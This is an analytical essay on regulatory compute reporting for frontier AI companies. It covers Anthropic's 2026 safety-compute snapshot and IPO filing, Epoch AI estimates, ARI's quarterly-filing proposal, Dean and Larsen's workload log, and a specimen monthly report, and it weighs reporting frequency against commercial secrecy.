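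Regular figures would also show changes within a company. A regulator may not know whether 5% of compute is a worrying share for internal agents, but it would see if the share rose to 30%. Ord thinks companies should have to disclose what their systems can already do and how they plan to improve them soon. Inference figures would help a regulator judge whether those disclosures were plausible.

Monthly totals also avoid much of the intrusion in Caputo's proposal. Ansari thinks monitoring individual queries is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that it is unclear how much of it privacy law allows. The government could receive a total for each purpose without seeing any queries. But the developer would have to supply the breakdown, because the cloud companies' records that Heim and colleagues would use to identify training runs won't necessarily show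 whether a model was serving customers or doing research.

That dependence on the developer is a strong objection. A company that wanted to hide an expansion of automated research could label some of the research as product testing, and the chips' activity might look the same. The reports would also miss open models that other people run on their own hardware. Ord expects inference to spread across more data centres and suppliers than training does, which would make outside monitoring harder.

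Officials could also read too much into the numbers. When Google announced that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objected that the figure mostly reflected computing effort rather than real use or practical value. A compute report is meant to measure computing effort, but an increase could mean more customers, longer reasoning or wasteful software. Total compute could also fall while models became more capable, if the company found a more efficient way to run them.

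Companies also have commercial reasons to object. Competitors could use monthly inference figures to see how quickly demand was growing and, with revenue figures, to estimate the cost of serving each sale. Confidential filing would address most of that concern. It is harder to say what the government would do with the information. If no amount of inference triggers any consequence, officials may never use the reports. If they add a threshold later, they will face all the problems that made them avoid one.

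The case for reporting compute is strongest for internal inference, which is most closely connected to risk and raises few customer privacy concerns. A company could report the compute used for research agents, data generation and monitoring separately, while giving only a total for customers and the share used by unusually long tasks. If internal use rose sharply, the regulator might then ask which models the agents were running on, what they were allowed to do, and who was checking their work.

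## What companies have disclosed about their compute, 2026

Anthropic has published part of the internal breakdown that a regulator would want. On 17 September 2026, it released figures on how it had divided its research compute during one week in July. The release came days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI. The prospectus for its share offering, filed in late October, gave the dollar cost of all its compute and of serving customers.

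### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic's September post covered how much AI research and development (R&D) AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. It included compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic also discussed how a company could use such figures to reserve some of its compute for safety work or limit the share available to AI research agents.

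The snapshot ran from 13 to 20 July and produced two percentages:

- Safety work used about 6% of the compute that went to AI R&D.
- Within AI-driven R&D, the part that AI agents carry out, safety work used about 12% of the compute.

Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives examples of what counted as safety work: alignment (getting models to behave as people intend), interpretability (finding out how they work inside) and evaluations.

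Some projects serve both safety and capability, and how a company classifies them can change its reported safety share a lot. If 6% of its R&D compute goes to work that is mainly about safety and another 4% to projects that help safety and capability equally, the company could report 6% or 10%. The lower figure is better to publish because companies have a reason to make their safety share look high. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls its estimates conservative. The company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method, so a rival's 10% might cover the same work as Anthropic's 6%.

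Anthropic also warns that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort, since some safety research depends more on people than on chips. Safety's share of compute can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If a company uses 6,000 of its 100,000 R&D chips for safety, the share is 6%. If it then starts a training run on 50,000 additional chips, the share falls to 4% with no cut to safety work. A figure from one week in July could come from before, during or after such a run. Regular figures would make it easier to tell a temporary dip from a lasting change. According to Business Today, Anthropic says other AI companies could publish comparable measurements regularly, and Lifland wants all frontier companies to do so with outside auditing.

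Some news reports got the two percentages wrong. EconoTimes reported that AI-driven R&D made up about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute, but that figure measures how much of the agents' research concerns safety, not how much research they do. Ghaffary's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". But the percentages apply only to R&D compute, and they cover safety research in general. Anthropic reported the monitoring of its agents as a separate measurement in the same post.

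The correct figures do limit the number that EconoTimes thought it was reporting, the share of Anthropic's R&D compute used by AI-driven R&D. If AI-driven R&D is part of the same R&D total, its safety work can't use more than the 6% of that total that all safety work uses. Safety work is 12% of AI-driven R&D, so AI-driven R&D used at most about half of the total. If it used 20%, for example, its safety work would account for 2.4 of the six percentage points. The other 3.6 points would come from the remaining 80% of R&D compute, 4.5% of which would go to safety.

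Whatever the exact split, safety had a larger share of the compute used by agents than of the remaining compute. Large training runs use enormous amounts of compute for capability and probably fall mostly in the remainder, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that agents care more about safety or that people assign them to it more often.

### The share-offering filing

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* compares this with the cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude, Anthropic's model, for paying customers. It then estimates the rest:

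| Compute cost | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filing |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filing (cost of revenue) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware estimate |

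The widely quoted figure of 66% for training, research and internal use is an estimate by Tom's Hardware, which divided $5.93 billion by $8.95 billion. Anthropic did not disclose the figure. It looks fairly safe as a minimum, because Tom's Hardware subtracts the whole cost of revenue and its highest estimate for free access.

Over the year, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold, but the cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold, while the estimate for training, research and internal use rose fivefold. That category's minimum share of the total rose from about half to two-thirds. Some of this may reflect cheaper serving rather than a deliberate shift toward research. But Anthropic wrote that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, so it could probably have sold more of the compute it used for research.

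These proportions seem to conflict with the ratio of one to four between training and inference compute in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. OpenAI's spending in 2024 looked more like Anthropic's, with $5 billion for R&D and $2 billion for inference, according to an Epoch AI estimate summarized by Longterm Wiki. Much of the conflict may come from the categories, since R&D includes experiments and internal use as well as training. An agent that writes research code inside Anthropic uses inference compute, but its cost presumably appears in the accounts as R&D. The accounts therefore don't separate internal inference, the kind most closely connected to risk, from other R&D.

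Applying the 6% safety share to two-thirds of the company's compute gives about 4% of the total. At the third quarter's rate of spending, that would be about $30 million a week. This estimate is rough because it combines a share from one week in July with a split from the previous six months, and because some of the internal use in the accounts may not be AI R&D.

Anthropic didn't disclose how it divides costs between training, research and serving, and described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported how this worked at a group of Amazon data centres with a million chips. Most of the chips ran inference. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evenings and paused the training during the day, when customers needed more compute.

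Accountants could reasonably divide the cost of a chip used for both training and serving customers in several ways. Suppose the chip rents for $48 a day, serves customers for 14 hours, trains a model for six, and is idle for four. Dividing the rent by hours of use assigns 70% of it, or $33.60, to serving customers. If the company keeps the idle hours in reserve for sudden customer demand, it could assign those to serving as well, which raises the share to 75%. If it treats training as a by-product of chips it needs for customers anyway, it could assign almost the whole $48 to serving. A company that changed methods between two quarters could therefore appear to have changed how it uses its chips.

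The filing also gives some idea of future capacity. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts the company's commitments at about $895.4 billion in the amended version, substantially all of it for compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year. These figures resemble the forecasts that monthly reports would need, but they cover many years and don't show how the company plans to use the chips. Anthropic can also leave some of the agreements early. For example, it can cancel its deal with SpaceX's AI business on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027.

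### Epoch AI's estimates and other companies

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a summary of research from 18 November 2026, estimates that the two largest independent laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, are increasing their compute spending fourfold and threefold a year, respectively. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Other figures support the estimate for Anthropic. The company spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is 17 times what it spent in 2023, or average growth of slightly more than fourfold a year. Sacra, a research site on private companies, puts the spending at $18.808 billion for the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times the $4.381 billion for the same period of 2025.

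Outsiders had much weaker evidence before the filing. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* used press reports of Anthropic's own projections to divide its 2025 expenses into R&D compute, other compute and everything else. It couldn't separate staff costs from other expenses. Estimates based on leaked projections can show a trend over several years, but they probably wouldn't show a shift in compute between research and serving customers over a few months.

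OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting, which the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter by Cape Fear Advisors, notes that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. This gives an idea of what OpenAI spent on compute, but some of the payments may have been for other things.

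Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' internal use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Those prices aren't OpenAI's costs, and growth that fast can't last long. But if it continued for five months after a snapshot like Anthropic's, usage would be 32 times higher than at the time of the snapshot. Annual snapshots are far too infrequent to track growth at that rate, and even consecutive quarterly figures would differ by a factor of eight.

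In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's internal figures for perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, and proposed it as a shared metric for pacing efforts. Because perplexity measures results instead of inputs, it can reveal progress from better algorithms that a compute report would miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz objects that it covers only pre-training and is hard to compare between companies whose models split text into tokens differently. He points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little by this measure, although they came out almost three years apart and reasoning training had greatly improved the models in that time.

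OpenAI has published perplexity figures and Anthropic has published compute allocation figures, but neither has published both. The two would be more useful together. If the perplexity of a company's models fell quickly while its pre-training compute stayed the same, better algorithms or data would be the likely explanation. Anthropic says it wants to relate inputs such as compute to outputs such as capabilities, according to Infobae.

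Company accounts are less helpful for Google and Meta because, as Epoch AI notes, only some of each company's chips go to its AI laboratory, so total spending on data centres doesn't show how much compute its frontier models receive. Outsiders would need an internal breakdown from each company to compare its laboratory with Anthropic.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, reported in its share-offering filing that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month at the full rate for capacity at SpaceX's Colossus data centre, according to Analytics Drift's *Today's signal*. Filings by a buyer and a seller can give outsiders two accounts of the same contract, though neither records what Anthropic ran on the chips.

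Even full disclosure by these companies would leave out much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world total at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest matters less for frontier training, but a lab can rent some of it on short notice, as Anthropic did when demand exceeded its capacity.

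### Why dollars don't convert into operations

Anthropic recognizes compute expense as the capacity becomes available, so an idle chip costs it as much as a busy one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company must make many of its payments whether or not it uses the capacity. The reported expense is therefore closer to a measure of capacity than of period use.

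The price of that capacity also varies. According to Sacra, Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more per unit. If all of that fell in the quarter, it was about half of the $9.863 billion bill. If short-term compute cost 50% more, the same compute would have cost about $3.3 billion under a long contract, and the total bill would overstate the quarter's compute by about a fifth. In May and June, by contrast, Anthropic paid SpaceX a reduced rate while moving onto the new chips. Spending could therefore have risen much more sharply than compute between the second and third quarters.

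Newer chips can have the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter than in the second, but that the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Anthropic uses TPUs along with chips from Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, but its filing doesn't give the proportions. "Infrastructure" may also include storage and other equipment that performs no training.

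By a rough conversion, the $9.863 billion bill could represent anywhere from 1.2 × 10^27 to 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, a twelvefold range, depending on price and utilisation. If an H100-equivalent costs between $1 and $3 an hour, the money buys between 3.3 and 9.9 billion GPU-hours. An H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour at 10% utilisation, which Epoch AI assumes for inference, and about 1.4 × 10^18 at 40%, a typical rate for training. The range does not account for the difference between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. A company's own GPU-hour logs would remove the uncertainty about price and, if they also recorded utilisation, most of the rest.

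Percentages avoid the problem of price, but a report also needs to give total compute. If Anthropic's R&D compute quadrupled in a year and safety work kept its 6% share, safety compute would also quadruple, but the percentage alone would not show the increase.

| | Anthropic's July snapshot | Anthropic's accounts | Epoch AI's spending estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Safety work's share of R&D compute, under Anthropic's own definitions | Cost of serving paying customers, with other uses left to estimates | A rough split between R&D and other compute, where data permits |
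| Trend | None from a single week | Changes between quarters, distorted by prices and accounting methods | Growth over several years at more than one company |
| Threshold crossing | Cannot show it | At most, rules it out for a company with a small bill | At most, rules it out for a company with low spending |

As in the three-month ledger, a large company's total compute can't show whether one of its models has crossed a threshold. Even the low estimate of the compute covered by Anthropic's third-quarter bill is 12 times the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

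A small developer's accounts could be enough to show that it is below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At $1 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that much compute would cost about $70 million, or half that if the chips ran 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation. A developer that had spent only $20 million on compute in total, and had not built on another developer's model, would almost certainly be below the threshold. It could still be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would take about $7 million of compute on the same assumptions. The spending total would have to include free computing credits at their market value, because a cloud company that invests in the developer may provide chips that never appear in the developer's cash spending.

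## Proposals for regular compute reports, August to November 2026

Anthropic chose what to measure in its July snapshot, which week to cover and when to publish. By late November 2026, there were two proposals for regular reporting that would take most of those decisions away from the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants confidential quarterly filings on how much AI research runs without people directing it. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish an account of everything their chips did, perhaps every two weeks. Neither proposal calls for a monthly report, but together they cover most of what one would need.

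### ARI's quarterly filings

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal law on the largest AI developers. ARI released it soon after AI cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as Rocco notes in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*. The law would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The spending test resembles the one New York dropped, but it counts all of a company's training instead of one model's, so a developer that has just trained a model above the compute threshold would usually meet the spending test too.

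Most of the plan covers safety standards and government inspections. It gives automated AI research a separate disclosure system because, ARI argues, such research could speed up progress in every other dangerous area until the standards were out of date. People also supervise less of the work as automation grows, so a government that waits will have less time to set up reporting. Companies hold the evidence on whether automation makes progress accelerate out of control or stall, and they have reasons to keep it private.

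ARI bases its timetable on US securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly accounts and report certain major events within days. AI developers would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they had automated their research and development. The statute would set four broad categories of activity, including safety, evaluation and oversight, and the regulator would decide the subcategories and measurement rules.

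The main measure in each category is the share of compute that goes to autonomous work. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI replaced, but only as a supplement. That is the right priority because compute use leaves records that others can check, unlike estimates of saved time.

Each filing would also describe human review, including the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. If people check 2,000 outputs each quarter while the total rises from 10,000 to 40,000, that share falls from 20% to 5%. ARI would also ask whether people can step in before an output becomes part of other work, whether they have the time and information to judge it, and whether they keep real control over decisions. These things can't be determined from a compute share, so it makes sense to include both compute and human review in the same filing.

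The filings would be confidential, but the public would see summaries for the safety category and an annual government report that combined the companies' figures. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for errors they corrected in good faith. ARI also promises that no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, which should make companies more candid.

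A federal task force was working out how the government should oversee AI when *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the plan in late October. President Trump had set up the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and given it 120 days, until 1 February 2027. The task force is considering mandatory reporting by AI developers, but a central priority is incidents in which AI systems cause harm, according to *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (MeriTalk, 2026). Incident reports alone would not give the government regular compute figures.

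### Dean and Larsen's workload log

Dean and Larsen start with a database. Each company would log every workload, from a customer's request to a training run, with the GPU-hours it used, the type of chip and the time window. One of their sample entries is a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours. The other fields depend on the kind of workload:

| Workload | Who ran it | What it used | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
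| R&D | Owner | Code and datasets | The agent that started the job; the workloads and agents the job started |
| External inference | Customer's account key or login | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Account key | Model, tokens, transcript | AI R&D jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens, transcript | The workloads it monitors |

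The log would leave out transcripts where the company has agreed not to retain a customer's text.

The links between entries are the most useful part of the design. A research agent might use only 100 GPU-hours itself but start experiments that use 100,000. Without the links, the log would show a small inference job and large, apparently unrelated experiments.

The log needs more fields to be useful for laws that set compute thresholds. R&D entries don't have to name the model being trained, so an official would have to work it out from the code and datasets. The entries also don't include utilisation or the number format, so nobody could accurately convert the GPU-hours into operations.

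Once it has the log, the company measures all its chips in one unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and staff then sort the workloads into capabilities and non-capabilities work. Capabilities work covers experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these activities.

A project that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work, which removes the easiest way to inflate the safety share. Dean and Larsen admit there are many edge cases, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't use its "non-capabilities" compute to make large capability gains.

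The last step is to estimate idle compute. Their sample company ends up with this split:

- 64% capabilities R&D;
- 19% serving customers;
- 4% safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse;
- 4% non-capabilities R&D;
- 7% idle;
- 2% customer use that feeds back into training.

A summary image for the proposal lists capabilities R&D as 66%, presumably because it includes the 2% of customer use that feeds training. Non-capabilities work makes up about 6% of the sample's R&D compute, similar to the safety share Anthropic reported for July, though the definitions differ.

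The public report would give the split, the method, the chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 non-capabilities projects chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Thirty draws would have a 96% chance of including a disguised capabilities project that used 10% of the compute reported as non-capabilities, and a 45% chance if it used 2%.

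Dean and Larsen suggest that companies begin by putting the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires them to publish. As soon as possible, they want it to be included in financial disclosures or required by a law with penalties large enough to deter false reports. They expect chief executives and boards would then want their staff to check the figures thoroughly.

### A specimen monthly report

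The hypothetical company from the three-month ledger must account for 72 million H100-hours a month. Its report for the second month might look like the table below. The main shares come from Dean and Larsen's sample, and the training run comes from the ledger. The figures for agents and experiments are invented.

| Use | H100-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities R&D** | 46.1 million | 64% |
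| Training run for model A | 28.1 million | 39% |
| Research agents' own inference | 9.0 million | 12.5% |
| Experiments, data generation and other work | 9.0 million | 12.5% |
| **Non-capabilities R&D** | 2.9 million | 4% |
| **Serving customers** | 13.7 million | 19% |
| **Customer use that feeds training** | 1.4 million | 2% |
| **Safeguard classifiers** | 2.9 million | 4% |
| **Idle** | 5.0 million | 7% |
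| **Total** | 72.0 million | 100% |

The three lines under capabilities R&D add detail to Dean and Larsen's public format, which includes internal inference in the R&D categories. Without these lines, the company would report 64% whether its agents used 2% of the fleet or 30%. The log already records internal inference, so reporting it separately should take very little extra work.

ARI's measure, the share of compute that goes to autonomous work, needs a more exact definition. Suppose the agents started half (4.5 million H100-hours) of the experiments and other work. If autonomous work means only the agents' inference, it takes up 18% of all R&D compute. If it includes the jobs they started, the share is 28%. If an agent also launched the training run, on a plan that people had approved, the share rises to 85%. Companies could avoid this ambiguity by reporting the agents' inference separately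 from the jobs they started, and by marking the jobs that a person had approved.

The R&D total limits how much compute any one model can have gained in the month. All R&D together used 49.0 million H100-hours, or about 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Customer use that feeds training would add about 3% at the same utilisation. Under these assumptions, a model started from scratch that month can't have reached 10^26 FLOP. But the limit doubles to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips ran 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, so the company has to report both precision and utilisation. The limit also doesn't cover compute that a model inherits from merged weights or from data the company generated in earlier months.

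The R&D total can't show that a model did cross the threshold. Over two months with the same total, the company could have added as much as 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to one model's training, or trained seven models with 2 × 10^25 FLOP each. Its allocation table would differ between the two cases only in the line for model A, and a report that gave only Dean and Larsen's categories would be identical in both.

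The specimen therefore needs a confidential annex with an entry for each large model. For model A, the entry would give 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the month, a running total of 9.1 × 10^25, and a further 2.0 × 10^25 planned for month three. It would also name the counting rule.

### What officials could do with the reports

The annex would let officials track thresholds. The allocation table is more useful for forecasting, as a dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, and it ruled out extra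 computing power as the explanation.

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, some sceptics replied that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Monthly figures for R&D compute and for research agents would let outsiders see whether the speed-up began when total compute rose or when agents took over more of the research, though they wouldn't settle the argument.

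Under ARI's plan, the regulator could also follow up on a report that warrants a closer look, either by examining the company's internal records or by sending in an accredited outside examiner. Suppose the specimen company's next report shows its research agents using 22 million H100-hours instead of nine million. The company would have broken no rule, but the regulator would have good reason to look at the log and would know roughly which entries to request.

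Comparing companies is harder because percentages can mislead. A rival that uses 30 million of its 36 million H100-hours for R&D has a higher R&D share than the specimen company, 83% against 68%, but uses 19 million fewer hours for it. Officials would need both hours and shares, measured with the same definitions and chip-conversion ratios.

The most demanding use of the reports is enforcing a limit on research compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as one option, that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities R&D, so the specimen company would have to cut it from 46.1 million H100-hours to 3.6 million. Idle chips make up 7% of the company's total, so it couldn't meet both minimums even if it stopped capabilities research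 altogether. The law would have to exclude idle chips from the total and say whether safeguard classifiers count as serving customers.

A company could get around the customer minimum by having an outside firm use its models to generate training data and send the data back. The log would show this as external inference. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Dean and Larsen's log has a field for customer use that feeds training, but data returned through another firm might not appear there.

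A percentage limit also weakens as a company grows. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, capabilities R&D falls from 66% of compute to 20%. If the company's total compute grew fourfold a year, 20% of it would equal the original 66% after about ten months. A lasting limit would have to set a number of hours or lower the percentage over time.

The AI Futures Project has its own doubts about fixed shares, because they would gain most of the extra time while models were still fairly weak, when extra time is least valuable. Ideally, the project would prefer limits based on how much risk each company was creating. But risk assessments rely on judgement, and it thinks a government could use them more easily than a compute share to punish a company it disliked.

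A limit would also change the consequences of an honest report. ARI's promise not to penalise truthful disclosures works when the filing only informs the government. If a law capped capabilities R&D at 20%, a company that truthfully reported 25% would be admitting a violation, so it would have a strong reason to misclassify some of that research. Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown under that kind of pressure, and they propose extra checks.

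### Whether pacing depends on compute reports

Lifland makes the broadest case for these reports. Pacing means deliberately delaying the date at which AI of a given capability is developed, and Lifland argues that nearly every way of doing it, short of shutting off the chips, needs verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). The argument has three steps:

1. Every pacing proposal needs a way to restrict the inputs to AI R&D. Even a rule that only requires safeguards needs a restriction, such as a halt to large training runs, for companies that haven't put them in place.
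2. A company can evade any such restriction by misdescribing the compute that auditors can see, or by doing forbidden work on compute they can't see.
3. Auditors therefore have to verify how the company uses its known compute and make sure that it has no other.

Lifland's first step is nearly true by definition for delaying AI development, since a government can hardly do that without restricting something. It is less obvious for safeguards, because a government can fine a company for missing them, as the state laws do for some violations, without having the power to halt its training. Lifland's claim holds if the fines are too small to change what a rich company does, which is quite likely.

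A proposal from the AI Futures Project would allow companies to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI R&D. The rule doesn't mention compute, but an auditor would still have to check that none of the company's chips were running a newer model for research. The company might also get around the rule by having an outside customer do the research with its newest model, or by using a rival's model.

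The conclusion goes a little too far. To enforce the nine-month rule, an auditor needs a complete inventory of chips and a log of which model each workload ran, but doesn't need to know whether customers account for 19% or 51% of the compute. Approval for large training runs is similar, because the auditor is looking for unapproved runs and can ignore most of the breakdown. The argument therefore shows that auditors need access to complete records, but gives weaker support for regular reports of how each company divides its compute.

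Lifland partly accepts this, since the proposal treats public disclosure as desirable but not strictly necessary. The AI Futures Project also thinks that whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify compute shares if the penalties were harsh. Lifland describes VCAD as both "required" and "highly desirable", and the second description is more accurate for some proposals.

Another argument is that if a government delays training runs but not research, unused efficiency improvements build up. If it holds up a run for a year while researchers make training three times as efficient, the run will get the equivalent of three times the compute all at once when it goes ahead. Lifland calls this build-up a software overhang and adds that China could steal the improvements in the meantime. Limiting research compute would slow the build-up, and verifying the limit would require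 something like VCAD.

How much this would help depends on how heavily research relies on large experiments. If researchers can find better algorithms with few chips, the limit won't slow them much. The AI Futures Project accepts that people would keep making inference more efficient even if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers. Lifland has "medium" confidence in the whole argument, which seems about right.

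### How often to report

A shorter reporting interval gives officials earlier warning, but it also creates more paperwork and reveals more to competitors if the reports are public. The table compares the options, assuming each regular report is due 15 days after its period ends.

| | Every two weeks | Monthly | Quarterly | After a material change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait to learn of a change | 29 days | 45 days | 105 days | About six days from discovery |
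| Growth during the wait, if use doubles monthly | 2-fold | 3-fold | 11-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Rise in reported share from a 10-day burst on 30% of the chips | 21 points | 10 points | 3 points | Depends on the trigger |
| Filings a year | 26 | 12 | 4 | As changes occur |
| What rivals could learn if the report were public | Roughly which fortnight a large run began | Roughly which month | The general trend | That something important had changed |

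The growth row uses the pace that Epoch AI found for OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents.

Shorter reporting intervals make brief projects easier to see but add noise. If a company devoted 30% of its chips to an unusual project for ten days, its quarterly average would hardly change. The project would stand out in a fortnightly report, but so would a product launch, a hardware failure or the end of a routine training run, and officials might spend much of their time asking about normal scheduling. Monthly reports would smooth out some of those swings and still show most projects large enough to matter.

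The interval matters even more if the law limits research compute, because companies will average their use over the period. Under a quarterly limit of 20%, a company could devote its entire fleet to capabilities R&D for 18 days and do none for the rest of the quarter. It would use the same total as if it had used 20% every day, but it could train a model in 18 days that would otherwise have taken 90. Under a monthly limit, the company could use its whole fleet for only six days a month.

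Cost is a weaker objection to frequent reports. The Commerce Department's 2024 estimate for quarterly reporting comes to about 330 hours a year for each of 15 companies. At the same number of hours per report, monthly reporting would take about 1,000 hours a year and fortnightly reporting about 2,100, or roughly the hours of one full-time employee. The larger expense is building the log and sorting the workloads, which a company has to do however often it reports. Outside auditing could cost a lot more if auditors had to check every report from scratch.

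Material-change filings are by far the fastest, but they can't replace regular reports. Suppose the rule requires a filing when the share of compute used by research agents rises by ten percentage points in a month. A company could raise it by two points a month, from 5% to 29% in a year, and never have to file. ARI's deadline of four business days also starts only when the company discovers the change, so a company that rarely checks its figures gets more time.

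The choice of trigger also depends on whom the filing is for. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies report AI incidents promptly to investors and cover AI strategy and risks in their annual reports. Companies would have to disclose what is material to the business, with material impacts taking priority over abstract capabilities. That standard is reasonable for investors, but a safety regulator would want to know at once if a company moved a fifth of its compute from one research project to AI agents, even if the move had little effect on profits.

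Strauss and colleagues wrote during a debate over the Trump administration's push to move away from quarterly corporate reporting. If the administration succeeds, ARI will lose the precedent for its timetable, but AI research will still change too fast for annual reports.

Monthly filings with prompt notice of material changes look like the best compromise for a regulator. They cut the longest wait by 60 days compared with quarterly reports, and fortnightly reports would cut it by only another 16. Fortnightly reports would make more sense under a strict limit on research compute, because a company might then gain a lot from a few weeks of hidden work.

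### Commercial secrecy and the case against a mandate

A compute breakdown can reveal a company's plans, though not its algorithms. If a rival saw model A's share of the fleet fall from 39% to 20%, it might well guess that pre-training had finished and a release was coming. Dean and Larsen's broad categories would reveal less, because other research could use the freed chips and keep the category's total at 64%. The project descriptions they propose sampling might reveal more than the percentages, though companies would only have to describe non-capabilities work.

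Confidential filing deals with most of this. ARI's proposal would protect the filings with security controls suited to their sensitivity and exempt trade secrets from public-records requests. But outsiders couldn't judge the figures for themselves. METR's study of Anthropic had the same problem. Anthropic shared more than METR expected but kept most of the evidence METR found convincing out of the public version, and METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

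A government could use both approaches. Companies would confidentially file the full monthly report, including the annex on individual models, and publish broad shares every quarter after a delay. Rivals would learn little about current projects, while researchers could still follow the trend.

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) want more openness than ARI but less compulsion. Their report for the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, asks companies to publish how they divide compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning, other later training, other research and commercial inference. It also asks for the ratio of compute used on AI-designed experiments to compute used on human-designed ones.

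They consider the secrecy concerns manageable because most leading laboratories in the US and China probably already know the general technical facts, and because the public interest in knowing how far each company has automated its research outweighs the commercial sensitivity. They would make an exception for some cutting-edge breakthroughs.

Even so, Fist and colleagues oppose a legal mandate to disclose this information. They would limit public disclosure mandates to risk management, including incident reports and the documents that set out how a model should behave. They support legal protection for whistleblowers and back the disclosure rules in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. Those rules would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, similar to the summaries that state laws already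 require.

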